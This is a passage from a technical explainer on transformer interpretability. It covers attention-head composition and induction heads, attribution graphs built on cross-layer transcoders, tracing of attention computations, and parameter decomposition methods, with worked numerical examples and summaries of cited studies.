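Freezing the attention weights hides another way in which heads interact, because an earlier head can change where a later head looks. Suppose an earlier head w has added W_OV^w u_i to the stream at position i, where u_i is the weighted average of the vectors it attended to. If x̄_i is everything else in the stream, the score of a later head r is

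(x̄_i + W_OV^w u_i)ᵀ W_QK^r (x̄_j + W_OV^w u_j)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One does not involve the earlier head, and in the other three that head's output enters the key, the query, or both. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proved that the normalised strength of the term with both cannot exceed that of the key or the query term, so it needs no separate score. The earlier head's output can also enter the later head's values, which produces the virtual heads.

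| Type | Contribution of the earlier head | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition (queries) | (W_OV^w u_i)ᵀ W_QK^r x̄_j, to the score | (W_QK^r)ᵀ W_OV^w |
| K-composition (keys) | x̄_iᵀ W_QK^r W_OV^w u_j, to the score | W_QK^r W_OV^w |
| V-composition (values) | A_ij W_OV^r W_OV^w u_j, to the output | W_OV^r W_OV^w |

If the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes to, the product is zero. This can easily happen, since a head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream. The composition score measures how large the product is relative to its factors:

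C = ‖M W_OV^w‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV^w‖)

Here M is (W_QK^r)ᵀ, W_QK^r or W_OV^r, depending on the type of composition, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Wang showed that for randomly oriented heads C² averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, this gives a score of about 0.036.

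### An induction head, token by token

In the text "A B C A", each letter stands for a token. B followed A the first time, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. The two-layer model makes this prediction in three steps.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about the previous token into the current position. The stream at position 2 now contains both the token B and the information that A came before it.

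In the second layer, a head known as an induction head compares its query with the keys at all four positions. The query at position 4 represents the current token, A. The keys, however, come from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote to. This is K-composition, and it adds the following term to the score, where e(t) is the vector for token t:

e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK^r W_OV^w e(t_{j−1})

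The term is large when the current token t_i is the same as t_{j−1}, the token before position j.

| Position | Token | Previous token | Match with the current token, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

Finally, the OV circuit of the induction head copies the token at the matching position, which raises the logit of B.

Suppose a match adds 5 to the score and everything else adds 0. Position 2 then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of the attention. If we ablate the previous-token head, all four scores are 0 and each position receives 25%. A occupies two of the four positions, so the induction head now promotes A more than B, although its own weights haven't changed. (Trained induction heads usually attend to the first token of the text when they find no match, and then add very little.)

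A component-by-component explanation could correctly describe the earlier head as copying information about the previous token. But we can't infer anything about B from that description, because later components could use the information in many ways. The later head's weights show that it looks for a match in a certain part of the stream and copies whatever it attends to, but we need the earlier head's weights to see that this part contains the previous token.

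The later head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token only when the earlier head is present. A label based on this attention pattern would therefore describe what the two heads do together. Such a label does predict B, and Elhage and colleagues agree that descriptions of this kind account for the model's behaviour on many tokens.

A different wiring can produce the same behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of such a wiring in GPT-2, which stores each token's position in the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head uses this position in its query (Q-composition), shifts it forward by one and attends to position 2, so the prediction is again B. The two mechanisms are a real counterpart to the two small programs that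 both compute 2x + 2.

### Finding the two heads in the weights

If this account is right, W_Eᵀ W_QK^r W_OV^w W_E should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, and W_U W_OV^r W_E should make each token raise its own logit. Elhage and colleagues tested this with eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Roughly, positive eigenvalues mean that groups of tokens raise their own scores or logits. Both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for all the induction heads in the model. Elhage and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of matching and copying but not proof, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens.

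They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

The original diagram of composition scores showed substantial composition with only one first-layer head, but a software error had affected it. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), the composition score mostly reflects the few directions in which the matrices are largest. The paper's alternative measure ignores size and measures the overlap between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads from. In a two-layer model, this measure was high only for the two pairs that joined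 a previous-token head to the top induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and was also relatively large for many other pairs.

Wang computed composition scores for all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small without choosing a behaviour in advance. One previous-token head, in layer 4, had the highest K-composition score with each of the model's five induction heads.

### Why one layer is not enough

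In a one-layer model, every head reads the stream before any other head has written to it. The score between two positions can therefore depend on the tokens at those positions, but not on the token before either of them. In "A B C A", when the heads read the stream at position 2, it doesn't contain the information that A came before B.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving one-layer models the missing information. They changed the keys so that each one could include part of the key before it:

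k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

The model learned a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did. Two-layer models with it improved earlier in training than usual.

A one-layer model might solve the task in some other way, but it would have to be very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that, for a text of n tokens, the number of heads times the dimension of the vectors times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows like the logarithm of n.

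In their proof, Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants to know one of them. They write a sequence with a question mark before the bit Bob wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end, so the correct next token is Bob's bit. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a weighted average. Alice can calculate her bits' share of it without knowing which bit Bob wants, and send him the result as a few numbers per head. Bob adds his own share and gets the answer. But a message that lets Bob recover any bit he might want must be at least as long as Alice's list. The heads must therefore carry that much information, however powerful the function that the model applies after its attention layer.

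### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict tokens better when they have more preceding text, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They tracked 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

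In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, so they relied mainly on correlation to suggest that induction heads account for most in-context learning there. They also found that some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One attends to the matching word in an earlier translation of the text, for example from English into French.

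Later work has narrowed the 2022 hypothesis. In-context learning also refers to few-shot learning, in which a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the demonstrated task. They ablated each type in 12 models while sparing the heads that scored highest as the other type. In models with over a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, except in the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models.

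However, Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and that the reverse never happens. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism.

The link between induction heads and copying has held up better. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying. These models developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, and copied more accurately. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer circuit can also weight every earlier context by how closely it resembles the current one, rather than only look for exact matches.

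But in a larger model, the mechanism involves more than a pair of heads. When Wang replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's five induction heads with their averages, the model lost 60.8% of its ability to copy random sequences. Wang had also used composition scores to identify a group of 30 heads that includes these five. Replacing the outputs of all 30 with their averages removed 94.7% of the ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30. Most of the other 25 heads have little effect individually, and some may act as backups.

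### MLP layers, normalisation and the number of paths

The path expansion is exact only for a simplified transformer. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to their input, so they can't be multiplied through like attention layers with frozen weights. They also contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the top induction head clearly reduced copying in three small models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer next to the head had as large an effect or larger, which an account based only on attention heads cannot explain.

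Normalisation causes a smaller problem. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales each vector to a standard size. The other steps of normalisation can be absorbed into the weights, but the rescaling factor depends on the input. This factor changes how much each path contributes, making paths through different layers hard to compare.

The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. With 12 heads per layer, each new layer multiplies the count by 13, since every existing path can pass through one of the new heads or bypass them all. A two-layer model has 169 paths and a twelve-layer model has about 23 trillion, even with frozen attention weights and no MLP layers.

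Many of these paths may be unimportant. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention weights in their two-layer model, removed every path that runs through two heads, and found that the loss changed little. They expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

Pairs of heads are much easier to study than whole paths. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and three types of composition make 28,512 possible connections. Wang selected 1,051 of them whose strength scores were unusually high for their type and distance. The scores come from the weights alone, so they show which connections the model could use. Finding out which ones it uses on a particular text requires running the model on that text.

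## Graphs that trace how features combine on a prompt

An attribution graph is an attempt to record the connections a model used to produce one token on one prompt. Most nodes are features, and each edge has a weight showing how much one node contributed to another.

### Why the graph is built on transcoders

MLP layers make it hard to attach a single number to the connection between two features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. How much a feature before the MLP layer affects a feature after it therefore depends on what else is active.

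Sparse feature circuits, an earlier method by Marks and colleagues, face this difficulty. The method also produces a graph with weighted edges, whose nodes are SAE features. It estimates effects using gradients, the rates at which a later quantity changes when a feature's activation changes slightly. But a gradient through an MLP layer gives only an approximation, which can be far off when the change is large. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites the study by Marks and colleagues of subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

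A transcoder computes the layer's output from its input through a few features, bypassing the neurons. One feature writes a vector that a later feature reads, and the first feature's effect on the second is a product of the two. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) showed that for a given input, transcoders and the OV circuits of the attention heads form an exactly linear graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model.

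### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

The matrix E_ℓ contains the directions that the features read, and D_{k→ℓ} contains the vectors that features in layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimises

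Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output and d_i is everything that feature i writes. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a strongly active feature is hardly larger than for a moderately active one, so it mostly discourages having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million, with 88 active.

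Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, produce a path of seven Copenhagen features that activate one another in turn. The cross-layer version replaces them with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may misrepresent the model. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on the two groups reinforce each other. If the model works this way, the shorter graph shows the wrong connections, even though its features are sensible.

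Ameisen and colleagues then replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder and run the result as a separate model. For the 18-layer model, this replacement model has the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test is fairly hard because it includes only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. On the other half of the prompts, reconstruction errors that build up from layer to layer change the answer.

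### A linear model of one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back in as error terms. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors of the normalisation steps at their values from that run.

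The local replacement model now produces exactly the same logits as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are right, since the error terms correct whatever the features got wrong. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only for the given input, because another input would need different error terms.

The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds of the features. Between one feature and the next, everything is linear, so the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has a simple definition:

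A(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ d_{s→ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t

Here a_s is the activation of the source, d_{s→ℓ} is the vector it writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target reads. The sum over ℓ runs from the source's layer to the one before the target's. J_{ℓ→t} describes how the frozen model carries a vector from layer ℓ to the target. It is a sum over all paths through attention heads and the residual stream, like the path expansion of an attention-only model. With a separate transcoder for each layer, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the sum over ℓ has only one term.

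Suppose the stream has two dimensions. A feature with activation 2 writes the vector (1, 0.5), and a later feature at the same position reads the direction (3, −2). If no attention head is involved, the weight between them is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and the edge is the activation times the weight, 2 × 2 = 4. If the features are at different positions, an attention head has to carry the vector from one to the other. A head that attends to the source with weight 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged would halve the edge to 2.

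The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

If the target receives 4 from the first feature and −1 from elsewhere, its total input is 3. This is above its threshold of 2, so its activation is 3. Without the first feature, its input would be −1 and it would be inactive. Contributions add up by construction in the local replacement model, but the effects of features in the original model may not add up.

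Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, likely output tokens and error terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show how the errors arose.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. If N is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence of one node on another, along paths of every length, is an entry of

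B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting leaves 55 nodes, and a setting that preserves 95% of the influence leaves 236.

The last step is to group features by hand into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. In another acronym prompt, which begins "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the answer "DAG", and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they form one supernode.

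Grouping relies more on human judgment than any other part of the method. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it but found no procedure that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* offers a clustering technique that reduces the manual work. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) made other steps easier by releasing an open-source library, described in *Circuit-Tracer*, that computes the graphs and connects to Neuronpedia.

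### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" with 98% probability. A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same in a single pass, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

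After pruning and grouping, the main paths of the graph are

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

The features for Dallas activate several features related to Texas, with some help from features for the word "state". Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the probability of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" group and partly directly. The graph also has a shortcut edge from the Dallas features straight to "say Austin".

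So far this finding is about the local replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model by setting the activations of a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal values. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that are not capitals.

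They also replaced the intermediate step. The prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" activates a group of features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features at a strength of −2 and switched on the California features instead. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. They repeated the swap with features from other prompts:

| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
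|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The later part of the computation evidently works with places other than Texas, including a former empire. The last three swaps needed a stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because features for places other than US states fit the circuit less naturally.

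If the graph has a direct edge between two groups, inhibiting the first will almost inevitably weaken the second, because the edge and the intervention rely on the same vectors and the same frozen attention. That result therefore doesn't really test the graph. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's answer. In the swaps, the answer changed as the graph predicted.

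### What labels alone would leave open

A catalogue would contain labels for all of these features, and all of them are active on the prompt, but the model could still have memorised "Austin" as the answer to a question about Dallas and a capital. The Texas features might be active simply because Dallas is in Texas, without affecting the answer. In that case, replacing them with California features would have left "Austin" in place. The swap changed the answer, which supports the path through Texas, although the memorised answer may still contribute when no features are replaced.

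The labels also don't establish what each feature does on this prompt. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, so a label based on its activations would put it with Texas. Lindsey and colleagues placed it in "say Austin" because the token it promotes most strongly is "Austin". Another feature, which they placed in "say a capital", promotes seemingly unrelated tokens but is often active just before the name of a country's capital. They grouped such features by considering their activations, outputs and place in the graph together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

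Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They estimate that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How much the error nodes carry

The transcoder for the 18-layer model leaves out about 11.5% of the MLP outputs, by a normalised measure of error, and the one for Haiku leaves out 21.7%. Two scores measure how this error affects a graph. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

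The two can differ a lot because errors enter at every step. If a tenth of each node's input comes from error nodes, a four-step path keeps only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of its influence.

In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness is nearly as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) changes how a cross-layer transcoder distributes its active features among the layers. On 100 prompts, this transcoder reached a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, up from 0.894 and 0.577 with the same number of features per layer. More than a third of the influence on the output still starts at error nodes.

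Error nodes can dominate a graph when the text is unusual. When Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the features for refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

One way to avoid these errors is to use the model's own neurons as nodes. Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace circuits of neurons, which requires no trained dictionary. About a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the answer by steering them.

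This seems to conflict with the comparison in *Circuit Tracing*, where both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues set all neurons below a fixed threshold to zero, which is only one way to make neurons sparse. The problem with neuron graphs may instead be their size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. A complete graph of neurons would therefore grow with the model.

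### Why attention looks where it does

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moves (its OV circuit) but not why the head attended where it did (its QK circuit).

For an induction head, the attribution graph leaves out the more interesting half of the computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which show that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. The graph omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this gap makes their graphs essentially useless.

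Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of the gap a few months later. If one writes the residual streams at both positions as sums of SAE features, with activations a_i and directions v_i, a head's score splits into terms for pairs of features:

a_i a_j v_iᵀ W_QK v_j

A large term means that feature i at the attending position and feature j at the other position together increase attention from the first position to the second. Other terms come from biases and from the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head, to find which heads need explaining.

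On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some heads record at the first "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The basic mechanism is the same as in the two-layer model, but these heads match a category of names as well as a particular token.

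More surprisingly, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that a model asked whether a banana is yellow recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. When the question contains "yellow", one set of heads connects the colour to the banana and activates a feature for plausible properties. When it contains "red", a different set of heads makes the connection and activates a feature for statements that don't fit. The different answers come from which heads carry the features on the word "banana". The features themselves differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the answers. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in the queries of these heads.

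The number of chains of attention heads through which two transcoder features can interact grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head in sequence. But SAE features don't bypass the MLP neurons, so the effects through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very near the given prompt. The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights. A head's attention weight on one position depends on its scores for all the others, and researchers still have to look by hand for the other positions that matter.

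*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* approaches the same problem without a dictionary. It divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable subspaces, and the attention score is high when the query and key align in one of them.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph holds for one prompt. The vectors that features read and write, however, are the same on every prompt, so part of each connection is too. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight:

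V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d_{s→ℓ})ᵀ e_t

If both features are at the same position, the edge between them is a_s V(s→t) plus any contribution from attention heads. A table of virtual weights would show how features connect throughout the replacement model, except through attention.

Most of that diagram is misleading because millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, even pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active on the same token.

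They therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

V(s→t) · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over a large body of text. A weight of 10 between features that never occur together becomes 0. For a feature that promotes names of games, many unrelated connections disappeared from the top of the list. The correction also discards real connections, though. If one feature reliably suppresses another, they will rarely be active together, and their connection will look unimportant. Haiku contains such a mechanism, in which features for well-known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Ordinary attribution graphs have the same weakness because they show only active features.

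Restricting the domain works better. On the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, Ameisen and colleagues could plot exactly when each feature is active, and most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Some features respond when one of the numbers has a certain property, such as ending in 6. These feed "lookup" features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feed features for sums ending in 5.

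The lookup features are necessary because of how the parts combine. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has an input of the form g(x) + k(y), so

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If it adds a separate contribution from each digit, its totals on those two prompts add up to the same amount as its totals on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. When both of the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such feature can recognise a sum in one step. A list of labels could include "sum ends in 5" without showing that an earlier layer has to combine the digits first.

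Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand. One reason is that virtual weights omit attention. Another is that the features are often too specific. They collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Different features do the same job on different prompts, so two graphs can show the same mechanism without sharing a node.

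Ameisen and colleagues say the goal of circuit research is to find interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that hold on every input, and that their graphs fall short of this goal. The model's weights are the same on every input, which is one reason other researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations.

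## Dividing or building a network so that its parts recombine

There are endless ways to divide a network's weights into parts. The small network that stores two features in one dimension computes h = x₁ − x₂, so its weights are (1, −1). One can write them as

(1, −1) = (1, 0) + (0, −1)

or as

(1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

Both sums equal the original weights. With (1, 0) and (0, −1), we can delete (0, −1) whenever x₂ is zero without changing the result. The two identical halves in the other sum have no separate functions, and the network needs both on every input.

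### Parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this preference for separable parts into a training objective. They write all of a network's weights as one vector θ and train a set of component vectors P_c of the same length. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, the weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but a single component can hold them all. Removing that component should change the output only on texts that depend on the fact.

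One loss makes the components add up to the original weights:

‖θ − Σ_c P_c‖²

Another makes a few components sufficient for each input x. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for x, keeps the top k, and penalises the difference D between the outputs of the reduced network and the original:

D(f(x, θ), f(x, Σ_{top k} P_c))

The last loss keeps the active components simple. It adds up powers of their singular values λ, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions:

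Σ_c Σ_i |λ_{c,i}|^p, with p between 0 and 1

This pushes most singular values to zero, so that each component uses few directions in few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on networks small enough that the correct components could be worked out in advance. In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the correct components are the five columns. Standard matrix factorisations can't find these five components because they return at most two for a matrix with two rows. The trained components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is perfect), but were about 11% too short.

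A harder case was a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Each neuron took part in several of these calculations, but the method still found a component for each calculation. Switching off half the components barely changed the output as long as the component for the active input stayed on. Some components also carried out part of a second calculation, and this happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

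The method was expensive, since every component is as large as the whole network, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction v_c from the layer's input and writes one direction u_c to its output. For every input, small auxiliary networks predict how important each subcomponent is, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g_c and 1 and penalises any change in the network's output. Turning a subcomponent with importance 0 partly or fully off should therefore not change the output. Another loss pushes the importances towards 0, since otherwise the auxiliary networks could give every subcomponent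 an importance of 1.

The new components for the five-feature network had the right length to within 1%. The method also contradicted an earlier result by Braun and colleagues, who had divided the output matrix of the 50-neuron network into about 100 components, one for each calculation. Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 subcomponents that are all active together, so the whole matrix is effectively a single component. They attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. They weren't sure beforehand what the right answer for this matrix was, so even toy networks don't always provide an independent check.

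### A complete decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, this was the largest model with a complete decomposition as of July 2026. (The decomposition leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits.)

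The main change is that training now chooses some of the ablations adversarially. It still switches unimportant subcomponents on and off at random, but it also searches for the combination that damages the output most. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

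Requiring the other components to be harmless when they are switched on rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, built only to produce the right output on that text. With one component switched on at a time, it would reproduce the model perfectly on the training texts but contain no information about how the model works.

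The same requirement lets explanations of single inputs combine. Let S₁ be the set of components the network uses on input x₁, and S₂ the set it uses on x₂. A network built from both sets together must still give approximately the right output on each input:

f(x₁, S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁, S₁) and f(x₂, S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂, S₂)

In principle, one could then merge explanations of single prompts into an explanation of, say, how the model closes brackets, and eventually of the whole model. Attribution graphs are not guaranteed to merge in this way.

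The full objective has five losses. Two penalise changes in the output, one under random ablations and the other under adversarial ablations. A third keeps the importances low, and a fourth keeps the subcomponents from leaving out much of the original weights. The fifth puts an extra penalty on subcomponents that are used frequently. Without it, one rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, for example by responding to strongly positive values along its reading direction in one context and strongly negative values in another.

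Training had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only 9,972. On an average token, 205 of them are important. How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which of them are switched on:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
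| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

All the parts together match the original model very closely. Using only the few parts that count as important on each token lowers performance noticeably, to the level the model had reached after about an eighth of its training.

Under adversarial ablation, the output changes more the longer the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this change as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, a value so high that little of the original behaviour can remain. They argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the network that are not in use. But they don't know how robust explanations need to be to combine. They nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready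 to be applied at scale" in the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

The number of parts seems stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas larger transcoder dictionaries continued to fill with narrower features. The parts themselves are less stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when two decompositions of this model start from different random values, their best-matching directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

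### What the subcomponents do together

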